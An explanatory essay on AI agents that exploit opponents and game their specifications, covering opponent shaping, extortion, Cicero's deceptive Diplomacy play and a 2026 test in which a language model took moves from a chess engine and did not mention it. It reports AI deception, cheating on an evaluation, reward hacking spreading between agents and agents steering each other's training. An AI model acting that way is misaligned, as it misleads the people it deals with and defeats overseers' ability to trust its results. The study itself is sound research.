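If Y always cooperates, only the outcomes in the first and third rows occur, so −4*v*_CC + 7*v*_DC = 0. Both players cooperate in 7/11 of the rounds, and X defects alone in the other 4/11. Y averages 3 × 7/11 ≈ 1.91 and X averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 ≈ 3.73. Their surpluses are 0.91 and 2.73, in the required ratio of one to three.

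Y can earn at most 1.91 against X's strategy. If Y always defects, X soon defects for good and both get 1. So a player who simply adapts to raise its own score does best, as Press and Dyson put it, to accede to the extortion. Whenever Y gains by learning to cooperate, X gains three times as much.

X controls the ratio of the surpluses but not their size. If Y refuses to cooperate, X earns no more than the mutual-defection payoff, and two extortioners who play each other also earn only that payoff. *Outlearning extortioners* describes "unbending" strategies that resist extortion in this way. They can foster fairness, because a learning extortioner earns more by demanding less. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion has also worked on people in long laboratory games.

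With a factor of 1, the relation reduces to equal payoffs. Setting φ to 1/5 then makes X cooperate exactly when Y cooperated in the last round, which is tit-for-tat. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* makes the same connection. Extortion and reciprocity are therefore closely related, and it should not surprise us that learning algorithms find both.

### An agent that discovered extortion

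*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, an agent that learned to extort. M-FOS plays a larger game in which each move is a whole match, whereas LOLA looks only one step ahead and assumes the opponent follows a particular learning rule. M-FOS observes the policies both sides just played, chooses its policy for the next match, and receives that match's payoff as its reward. The opponent then updates by its own rule, and the cycle repeats 100 times. M-FOS learns over many such sequences by ordinary trial and error.

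M-FOS doesn't need a model of the opponent's learning rule because the rule is part of the environment, and M-FOS learns from experience what works against it. The Go adversary didn't need a theory of KataGo's mistakes for the same reason. M-FOS was given its opponents' current policies in the prisoner's dilemma, but only their past play in the Coin Game.

The scores below use the payoffs from the LOLA experiments, so −1 is mutual cooperation and −2 is mutual defection.

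| Pair | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and plays a near-perfect response to it. M-FOS averaged −0.71, and the payoffs it offered lay close to a straight line in its favour, which is characteristic of extortion. If the opponent cooperated throughout, the opponent's average was −1.58 and the extortion factor would be about 3.

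The naive learner scored below −2, the payoff it could have guaranteed by defecting in every round, so it did worse than an extortion strategy could have made it do. M-FOS began with something like tit-for-tat until the learner was fairly cooperative, then alternated between an extortionate policy and outright defection. A naive learner needs several steps to find its best response, so it was always adapting to a policy that M-FOS was about to drop.

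M-FOS earned reward only for its own payoff, and nobody told it to extort its opponents or keep them off balance. But Lu and colleagues wanted to know how well an agent could do by shaping other learners, so by their standard these results are a success.

### Shaping that leads to cooperation

Shaping is also one of the best-known routes to cooperation, which is an objection to treating it as a danger. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) credits LOLA with showing that self-interested agents can reach socially optimal outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma if they have a suitable learning rule. Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as "a way to exploit a naive learner", yet the naive learner did better against LOLA, averaging −1.52, than against another naive learner, where it averaged −1.98.

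This is a good reason not to count shaping as a fault in itself, but a weaker reason to expect it to turn out well. M-FOS left the same naive learner worse off than an ordinary partner would have. Two M-FOS agents did cooperate, but Lu and colleagues started their training against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, because training two together from the start was unstable. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that training M-FOS against naive learners commonly leads to exploitation, while training two copies to shape each other leads to reciprocity.

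Two shapers can also harm each other. In the game of chicken, each player swerves or heads straight, and both lose 100 points if neither swerves. LOLA agents learned to head straight to teach the other player to swerve. This worked on most learners, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 points against each other. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they assume they can shape their opponents without having to adapt in turn.

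One-sided compliance can also easily be mistaken for cooperation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes M-FOS as guiding an ordinary learner in the Coin Game towards "socially optimal cooperation". Only the learner cooperated, by starting to take more coins of its own colour. Lu and colleagues report that it finished with −24.62 points while M-FOS collected 44.26. By comparison, two ordinary learners playing each other got 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents got 20.56 each.

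### How much a learner can lose

M-FOS's opponents were simple, and a better learner might be harder to exploit. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proved limits on exploitation for a large class of learners. A learner's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, with the opponent's moves unchanged. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Libratus, which kept running totals of regret, used a method from the same family.

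The benchmark for playing against a learner is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could get by announcing a mixed strategy in advance and letting the opponent play a best response. Under mild assumptions, a player's average payoff against any no-regret learner can get arbitrarily close to this value. The player can't beat it in the long run if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same total, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner satisfies a stricter condition called no swap regret. But in some games where the learner has three actions, the player can beat it against "mean-based" learners, which mostly play whichever action has the best record so far. Several standard algorithms are mean-based.

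Deng and colleagues give an example of such a game. In the version below, 0.1 replaces a small number that shrinks as their game gets longer. The strategic player picks the row, the learner picks the column, and each cell gives the strategic player's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the best record. The strategic player chooses Top for 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, whose record reaches +50, while Middle's falls to −500 and Right's stays at 0. Then the strategic player switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead within about 50 rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner a point every round, but its record is too low to catch up until the end. The strategic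 player collects 2 points in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

The learner ends with a total of zero, the same as if it had always played the best single action, so it has no regret. But it missed 450 points. Swap regret would reveal the mistake because it compares the learner's total with what it would have earned by playing Middle in every round where it played Right.

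These theorems are consistent with the results on extortion. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting beats cooperating against any fixed sequence of moves. A no-regret learner that chooses between the two actions anew each round therefore ends up defecting almost always, and an extortioner gets only 1 point a round from it. Extortion works on learners that adjust how they respond to earlier rounds. The no-regret learner avoids extortion, but it also gets 1 point a round instead of the 1.91 it could have gotten by giving in.

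The theorem on constant totals partly supports the suggestion that a Go program should keep updating while others attack it. In a zero-sum game, nobody can profit indefinitely from a no-regret learner. But a learner may not have a no-regret guarantee, and matches can be too short for the guarantee to matter. In repeated matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.20 points a round from a naive learner over 100 updates by leading it around in a cycle and staying a step ahead.

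Later work has refined these limits. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) includes a matching-pennies example in which one form of extra profit can't grow faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so that profit per round shrinks toward zero. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan against a mean-based learner. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) identify hard cases of such problems. This difficulty gives the learner only limited protection, since an exploiter needs a profitable plan, not the best one, and M-FOS found several by trial and error.

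### Rivals and training partners

An outside rival learns for its own purposes. For example, someone who enters a program in a prisoner's dilemma tournament has not asked it to help the other entrants improve. If the program leaves a rival with bad habits, it may have broken a rule or an unwritten norm, but it has not gone against what its designer wanted.

A training partner is different because the designers want the partner, the agent or both to improve. Libratus's self-play worked because both sides kept improving, and an agent that stunts its partner removes the pressure on itself to improve. If its score rises while the training no longer produces the improvement the designers wanted, that is specification gaming, even if every move is legal. AlphaStar's exploiters, for example, were useful because the main agents repaired the flaws that the exploiters exposed. An exploiter that prevented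 those repairs would have won more games but ruined the project.

The agent's training score can't distinguish the two ways of improving. If the agent's policy changes from π₀ to π₁ while its partner's changes from σ₀ to σ₁, the change in its score is

$$u(\pi_1,\sigma_1)-u(\pi_0,\sigma_0)=\big[u(\pi_1,\sigma_1)-u(\pi_0,\sigma_1)\big]+\big[u(\pi_0,\sigma_1)-u(\pi_0,\sigma_0)\big].$$

The first bracket compares the new agent with the old one when each plays today's partner. The second compares today's partner with yesterday's when each plays the old agent. Suppose an agent's win rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the designers test a saved copy of the old agent against the current partner. If the old agent also wins 80 per cent of its games, the whole gain came from the change in the partner. This doesn't show that the agent caused the partner's decline. The partner may have become worse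 only against this agent, so designers would also want to test it against opponents from outside the pair.

PAIRED is a real case of this kind. A challenger sets tasks for two learners, the protagonist and the antagonist, and its reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), which introduced the method, explains that the challenger is meant to set tasks worth practising. If scores run from 0 to 10, a trivial task gives both learners 10 and an impossible one gives both 0, so the challenger gets no reward from either. It gets the most reward from tasks that the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't do yet. As the protagonist masters these, the challenger has to find harder ones.

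The challenger was intended to favour the antagonist to this extent. The antagonist's score is meant to show what a good player could achieve on the task, so the gap between the two learners' scores estimates how much the protagonist still has to learn. That estimate makes sense only if both learners face the same task. In the robot test that Dharna and colleagues describe, the challenger pushed the protagonist harder, so the two robots were in effect doing different tasks. Suppose nobody could score more than 1 under the harder pushes, and the protagonist scored 1. It would have nothing left to learn there, but if the antagonist scored 10 under gentle pushes, the challenger would still earn 9.

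The challenger satisfied its literal objective but defeated the purpose of having a challenger, because it found a way to gain from the protagonist's failures without giving the protagonist anything useful to practise. Its job was to shape how the protagonist learned, as a good coach does, so that influence alone isn't grounds for objection.

The challenger did not need to look ahead to do this, because harder pushes widened the gap immediately. A challenger trained like M-FOS, on its total reward over the whole course of training, would have a further reason to hold the protagonist back, because everything the protagonist learns narrows the gap that the challenger is rewarded for. Designers could remove the trick seen in the robot test by fixing the forces before either robot moves and applying the same ones to both, but a challenger that looks ahead might still prefer tasks that teach the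 protagonist nothing.

### Language models that train together

Developers now train language models against one another too. The *'MARL' directory*, the writer Gwern's reading list on multi-agent learning, includes SPIRAL, a 2025 method from Liu and colleagues that uses self-play on zero-sum games to improve a model's reasoning. The games are only a means to that end, so a model that won by getting its partner to play badly would not be doing what its developers wanted. A single model playing both sides can hardly keep its partner weak without becoming weak itself. The risk seems greater when separate models train together, or when one model has learned to behave differently in each role.

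Language models can also influence each other without further training, because they adapt to what they read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent also cheated. When they moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record before. The experiments show that an agent could easily change how its teammates behave, but they don't show any agent cheating for that purpose, so this is not opponent shaping.

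In *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, Khoriaty and Riché (2026) conjecture that agents could use such influence to steer training itself. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more common when it leads to reward, and agents that work together partly determine each other's rewards because they can help or hinder each other. Suppose agents sometimes write out their reasoning in full and sometimes keep it short, and succeed at half their tasks either way. If their teammates prefer short reasoning and help accordingly, so that the success rates become 60 per cent for short reasoning and 40 per cent for full, training will make short reasoning more common even though it was no more effective in itself.

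Khoriaty and Riché call this social sanction gaming and label their post "conceptual and speculative". They argue that training might not discourage it, because an agent may lose little reward by choosing whom to help. They acknowledge that this depends on how the designers set up the rewards. An agent that shares its team's reward loses some of it whenever it hinders a teammate.

The conjecture also depends on strong assumptions about the agents. They would have to recognise the behaviour they favour, and enough of them would have to favour the same behaviour for long enough to outweigh everything else that affects success. The PAIRED challenger did learn to treat two learners differently, but it was rewarded directly for doing so. For social sanction gaming, agents must have preferences about what training produces and act on them even when they get no reward for it.

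In a competitive game, such an agent could punish an opponent by beating it, which would look like good play. The evidence would be games it lost to opponents it favoured and could normally beat.

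## Human opponents

Beating a program harms nobody, but a person who plays against one can lose money, time or trust in other people. Whether the agent treated that person fairly is a moral question about what it did to them. It is separate from whether the agent gamed its specification, which depends on what its designers wanted. For example, the StarCraft agents that farmed shields gamed their reward without wronging anyone. If someone builds a card program to cheat pensioners and it does so, it wrongs them, but this isn't specification gaming because the program does what its designer wanted.

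The two questions overlap when designers want their program to treat people fairly, because an agent that wins unfairly then both fails its designers and wrongs its opponent. To judge what is unfair, we need to know what the opponent agreed to.

### The argument from consent

Many people would say that a human opponent makes no difference, because players accept that others will try to beat them. The argument goes as follows:

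1. People who choose to play a competitive game accept that their opponents will try to mislead and defeat them by the means the game allows.
2. Using the weaknesses in someone's play is one of those means.
3. It does not wrong people to treat them in ways they have accepted.
4. A program therefore does not wrong a human opponent by exploiting that person's weaknesses within the game.

A bluff in poker is an attempt to make someone believe something false, but players agree to bluffing when they join a game. The professionals who lost to Libratus also knew they were facing a program.

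But people can only agree to what they know about, as the case of Phil Ivey's croupier showed. The argument from consent is strongest when players know they face a machine, have agreed to let it exploit this kind of weakness, and are not affected after the game ends. Customers and trading partners may never have agreed to play.

### How Cicero chose its messages

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom controls a European power just before the First World War. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their moves at the same time. A unit that attacks alone usually fails, so players need each other's support. Their agreements are not binding, and a well-timed betrayal can win the game.

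In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 online games of Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that it averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. Cicero combined a language model with a planning program, and worked roughly like this:

1. It predicted what every player was likely to do, based on the board and the conversations.
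2. It picked its own best move against those predictions. For the person it was writing to, it picked the move that would help Cicero most among those the person seemed likely to make.
3. The language model wrote several candidate messages to fit this pair of moves, which Bakhtin and colleagues call the "intent".
4. Filters removed candidates that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would probably worsen Cicero's result.

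Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its latest plan.

The language model learned from 40,408 games between people, who often lied. To keep it from learning to lie, the researchers used a separate model, trained on exchanges in which the players seemed truthful, to label each message with the moves an honest player would have meant by it. The language model could therefore learn how people describe a given plan even from liars' messages, and during play Cicero gave it the real plan. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93 per cent of its unfiltered messages to be consistent with the plan. In another test, the filter caught 65 per cent of contradictions.

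Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that they kept Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". But the design tied Cicero's messages only to the moves it was planning at that moment.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, described some of the consequences to Dharna and colleagues. If Cicero plays France and plans to attack England, any message that fits the plan may warn England, which would worsen Cicero's result. The last filter therefore rejects every candidate message, and Cicero sends England nothing. Zijlstra said that Cicero also went quiet when an ally rejected its plan and proposed a worse one.

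If Cicero still planned to work with the person, it quite often apologised in the next turn, saying that it had not seen their message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often forgave it, at least the first time. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned the excuse from human games, where people often say such things after a silence. The excuse was false, but a rule about planned moves could not catch it because the excuse was about the previous turn.

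Cicero's omissions were part of its design. Noam Brown, who also worked on the system, said in Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* that the team filtered out the most extreme deception, but that in some situations "the bot will strategically leave out information". Cicero's false apologies are harder to reconcile with Meta's stated aims.

### The charge of deception

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the records of Cicero's games and called it "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. This definition applies to a program whether or not it has beliefs or intentions.

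In their main example, Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea, then promised England it would help defend the area. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia after agreeing not to, and said it had expected Russia to betray it first. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

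*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* records that Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, said the system was "designed to never intentionally backstab". He added that it sometimes changes its mind. Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

*We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the dispute, points out that Cicero technically could have meant each message when it sent it. Cicero replanned after every message, so it might have intended to attack, then to defend, then to attack again. The essay calls this an absurd way to think about deception and concludes that Cicero gamed a specification with many loopholes. The conversations alone do not show whether Cicero's plan changed this way, since it may instead have sent a message that contradicted its plan and that the filter missed.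 Either way, England did not get the assurance people expect from an honest promise, that it will last until the end of the turn.

Betrayal is part of Diplomacy, which is the obvious reply to Park and colleagues. Park himself told Courthouse News that "backstabbing is a very important part" of the game. Meta answered the criticism by saying that its researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy. Under the argument from consent, this is a good defence against a complaint from the player who lost as England. It is a much weaker answer to Park's complaint that Meta said it had built a largely honest program when, on his evidence, it hadn't.

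Diplodocus, another Meta program from 2022, betrayed a player in a similar way but drew no such complaint. It played a version of Diplomacy without messages, in which players signal through their moves. Zijlstra recalled a game in which he was Austria and Diplodocus, as Italy, entered one of his home territories. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units when this served no tactical purpose. He took these moves as an offer of alliance. When he started to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. It may have misled him as thoroughly as Cicero misled England, but its designers had not promised that it would play honestly.

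Whether Cicero gamed its specification depends on why Meta wanted it to be honest. If Meta valued honesty only as a way to win, a lie that helped Cicero win was not a failure. Some evidence supports this reading. Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked with Meta, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, and Zijlstra gave a similar reason for tying its messages to its plans. But Meta also presented honesty as an achievement in its own right, and the public took it that way. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* said Cicero "always plays straight".

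If Meta wanted honesty for its own sake, the false apologies and the girlfriend excuse were specification gaming, because they complied with the rule about planned moves but defeated its purpose. They were a mild case, though, because the language model learned by imitating people. Its training didn't reward it for inventing excuses, and the filters merely failed to remove them.

### How often Cicero broke its word

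Park and colleagues give examples but no rates, so their evidence doesn't show whether Cicero was less honest than the people it played. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure this in 24 new games. People filled two to four of the seven places in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the rest. The human players knew a program was taking part. They marked each message they sent as true or false, and each one they received as a suspected lie or not.

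The researchers also trained software to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the moves that followed. This table gives each kind of event as a share of the messages sent. The rates for deliberate lies are shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient.

| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments | Deliberate lies | Suspected lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.8% | not recorded | 14.4% |
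| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | about 5% | not recorded |
| Person to person | 1.5% | about 2% | 7.1% |

Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did, but people suspected it of lying twice as often. Such suspicions were unreliable. In messages between people, players correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that senders had marked.

The rates of broken commitments are rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were genuine. The software also checked only moves, so it would have missed false apologies and strategic silences. The results suggest that Cicero kept its promises fairly well by the standards of the game, but they don't show that it was honest in general.

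Deception may not have helped Cicero much. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped it win the game in which it betrayed England. But when Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of messaging gained a copy only about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count towards victory) than random messages did, a difference within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 more centres. Messages might matter more against people, but Cicero seems to have won mainly through its moves.

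### What the players knew

Meta did not tell the people in its 40 games that they were playing a program, though the website informed its users that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game included programs. In the supplement to their paper, Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person. They also expected disclosure to make the comparison unfair, because in earlier games without messages some players had tried to identify the program to attack it. After the research ended, they told everyone and asked the players' permission to publish their conversations.

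These are sensible scientific reasons, but they weaken the argument from consent. The players had agreed that rivals who wanted to win could lie to them, but they had not clearly agreed to confide in a program or to help test whether it could pass for human. Some of them would have played differently had they known, which suggests that the information mattered to them.

People may behave differently when they know they are playing a program. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, players became fairly good at identifying Cicero by the end of a game, and they lied to it more often than to each other. *On the Diplomacy AI* argues that because Cicero tends not to mislead, it is highly exploitable by anyone who knows this and asks about its plans every turn. Telling people that they are playing a program thus gives them a chance to exploit it in return.

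Cicero still did well with disclosure, winning 20 of the 24 games. This was partly because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, which would have given them about 14 wins if every place had had an equal chance. But Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers. Meta could probably have shown that Cicero was strong at Diplomacy without hiding that it was a program, although it could not then have tested whether people would notice.

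The girlfriend excuse raises a further problem because it was a lie about the world outside the game. People who agree to be misled about armies have not obviously agreed to be misled about who they are talking to. One reader's comment on *On the Diplomacy AI* plays down such worries by comparing Cicero to the computer opponents in the game Civilization, which may attack after signing a peace treaty. That comparison works for the broken promises but less well for the excuse, because everyone who plays Civilization against the computer knows it is a computer.

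### People who refused extortion

Knowing about the machine does not always help people resist it. Some of the best evidence comes from extortion strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. These strategies give a player a fixed multiple of the opponent's surplus, while the opponent still does best by cooperating.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a program. The instructions did not say whether the opponent was a person or a computer. Thirty students faced one of two versions of an extortionate program, the stronger of which was designed to earn three times the student's surplus. The other thirty faced a generous program, which encouraged cooperation but was not designed to earn more than its opponent.

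Both extortionate programs beat their opponents but earned less than the generous ones. The strongest extortioner averaged €0.192 a round, while the most generous program averaged €0.237. Students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortion and 67.7 per cent against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one of the thirty facing generosity.

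Refusing to cooperate cost students money, but it cost the extortioner far more. Against the strongest extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 per cent less often lost about €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029. The program's loss was 2.6 times the student's, close to the ratio of three that the strategy is built to enforce.

Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students only needed more time to discover that cooperation would earn them more, because students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants also said that equality had affected their decisions.

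*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested both explanations with 256 students. Some played 60 rounds and others 500, and half knew their opponent was a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only when the students knew this and had 500 rounds to learn. In that condition, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26, and cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred.

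The researchers suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from someone they think is human. If so, disclosure made extortion more profitable, whereas Meta had feared that it would turn players against Cicero. This does not justify secrecy, because the students who knew were free to refuse, and they earned more by giving in. But disclosure will not necessarily protect people from a bad bargain.

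D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people also try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, the attempt just destroys cooperation. In these experiments, the person being extorted could respond effectively within the rules, which makes it easier to accept extortion as part of the game.

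### Steering people's choices

Some weaknesses are much harder for a person to notice or defend. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to push people towards choices the researchers had picked in advance. They first trained a neural network to predict how people would behave in a simple task, then trained an adversary against this simulated person, and finally tested the adversary on real people. The method resembles the attack on KataGo, with a model of human behaviour in place of the frozen Go program.

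In one task, people chose between two squares 100 times, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary had to assign 25 rewards to each square but could choose when to make them available. People chose the square the adversary was steering them towards about 70 per cent of the time. The adversary achieved this partly by assigning the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose it.

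In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. The adversary arranged the order of the symbols so that people made about a quarter more mistakes. The third task was a ten-round trust game in which a person invested money with an adversary, the investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary learned to maximise its own earnings, and another learned to equalise the two sides' earnings. Both were fairly successful, so the same technique can serve a selfish aim or a fair one.

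None of these programs gamed its specification, because the researchers had asked them to steer people. It is less clear that the participants consented to being steered. They had agreed to take part in an experiment, but someone choosing between two coloured squares has little reason to suspect an opponent, let alone one that times the rewards to suit their habits. A poker player who folds too often, by contrast, can notice the pattern and change it.

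Players plausibly consent to the use of their mistakes in the skills that the game tests. A chess player agrees to have bad moves punished, including hurried ones, but has not agreed to let a program time its offers of another game for when they will be hardest to refuse. Players give this consent without listing their weaknesses before a game. Limiting it to weaknesses they can correct would be too strict, because beginners can't correct most of their chess mistakes and still agree to lose to masters.

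### Queen odds and clean racing

LeelaQueenOdds, a version of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, meets most of these conditions. It starts each game without its queen, a handicap so large that it would lose to a perfect opponent whatever policy it followed. Because every policy has the same worst case, policies can be compared only by their average results against fallible opponents. The program has to look for positions in which people make mistakes, even if a perfect opponent would find them easy.

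A chess program built to play people at a handicap needs some sense of the mistakes they make, because being strong at ordinary chess is not enough. The *'AI chess' directory*, a reading list on Gwern's website, includes a report that the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, one of the leading programs, 5–1 when Komodo played without one of its knights.

LeelaQueenOdds was built to exploit human error, so when it lures someone into a blunder it does what its designers wanted. Its opponents know that it is a program playing without its queen, and they come to it for that challenge. The condition it is least certain to meet is that the effects end with the game. The same directory lists a 2025 piece by Järviniemi on the "addictiveness & adversarialness" of playing against it. A difficult opponent can be addictive without anyone intending it, but a company that rewarded a program for keeping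 people playing would be exploiting something other than their weaknesses at chess.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman et al., 2022) describes the training of Sophy, an agent that races in the simulator Gran Turismo. Its designers wanted it to win, but also wanted to limit how it won. They rewarded it for progress around the track and for overtaking. In a simulator, ramming a rival or pushing one off the road can give a driver an advantage. Human drivers expect to be overtaken and outmanoeuvred, but they regard such contact as unsporting, and race officials penalise it.

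Those officials use judgement to decide who was at fault, and that judgement is hard to put into a reward. Wurman and colleagues therefore penalised Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it, and added penalties for contact that was likely to count as unsporting, such as hitting a car from behind. Sophy could still win with these penalties. It lost a team contest to leading human drivers by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

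A penalty that ignores fault can make an agent avoid contact so strongly that it gives way to anyone who drives straight at it. Sophy's designers had to make it neither too aggressive nor too quick to yield. Human opponents can also change whether a behavior counts as specification gaming. If the designers had only wanted fast laps in traffic made up of other programs, an occasional shove might have been harmless. But they wanted an opponent that people would accept as a fair racer, so an agent that won by shoving would not have met their goal.

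### The European ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, bans some forms of exploitation outright. Article 5(1)(b), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits selling or using an AI system when all of the following are true:

- the system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation;
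- its objective or effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially;
- the distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Ordinary game play fails several parts of this test. A habit of folding too often at poker does not come from age, disability or poverty, and losing a friendly game is not significant harm. A child who loses to a chess program may lose partly because of age, but the program has not led the child into harmful behaviour. Cicero's lies would be considered under Article 5(1)(a), which covers manipulative and deceptive techniques used on anyone, but that ban also requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

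A game can still fall under the ban. A gambling program that learned to recognise people in serious debt and tempted them to keep betting could meet every condition. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices include the example of a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

The words "objective or effect" make the legal test different from the test for specification gaming. Suppose a company rewards its betting program for revenue, and the program learns to exploit people in debt without anyone planning it. This is specification gaming only if the company didn't want revenue from such people. The ban can apply either way, so the company could not defend itself by saying that the exploit came as a surprise.

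## Language models told to win

Most of the programs described so far learned what to do from a score. A large language model also reads instructions in a prompt that describes the contest, and it has to infer what the contest is for and which means are allowed. The prompt is part of the specification, so a small change in its wording can change both how the model plays and whether a given way of winning counts as specification gaming.

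### "Ability" and "own reasoning"

In 2026 Dean Valentine tested whether leading language models would cheat at chess. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated the half that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra played White against a strong chess program, with no restarts or take-backs. The instructions described the task as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" and gave credit only for a win.

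In all 20 games, Astra took its moves from Stockfish, the same engine its opponent used. It won 19 games and drew one, and it did not mention the engine in its final message. The score therefore doesn't measure how well Astra plays chess.

Hoang then asked what "your ability" means to a model that OpenAI trained to use software tools. Such a model might count the tools on its computer as part of its ability. So Hoang linked the phrase to a short file that defined "your own ability" as what you can do through your own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines or forbid any tool. In five new games, Astra read the definition first, didn't use the engine and lost every time.

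To find out how little text would be enough, Hoang tried 41 wordings in three games each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each. The last column of the table gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for each count.

| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Your ability" | 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| The same, with the long definition | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
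| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| Three short definitions that mention reasoning | 0 of 10 for each | 0–31% for each |
| A short definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

These samples are small, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 20 out of 20 and 1 out of 10. The smaller differences are much weaker evidence. If "your own knowledge" worked as well as one of the definitions that had no engine games, all three engine games would still occur under "your own knowledge" about one time in ten. These results also cover only one model and one task, and Hoang could not afford to run the Claude model that Valentine had also tested.

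Following the new wording greatly lowered Astra's score. When told to use its own reasoning, it won one game and lost nine, and a loss earned no points. A model that maximized its score regardless of instructions would have kept using the engine.

Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. Hoang still regards the original experiment as partly valid, because a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the player should choose the moves. But if changing one phrase nearly ends the behaviour, it is harder to argue that Astra understood the rule and ignored it.

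Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, compared such a model to a genie that grants wishes only as precisely as you word them. In an experiment you can try every phrasing and see which one works, but to use the model safely, you need to know before you ask that it won't do something else you forgot to forbid.

The comparison slightly overstates how exact the wording had to be. Hoang's first definition worked, and the long search that followed was for a shorter one. But Hoang knew which word to define only because 20 games had already gone wrong, and someone setting a new task has no such warning. Long's point holds even if Astra misread every prompt in good faith.

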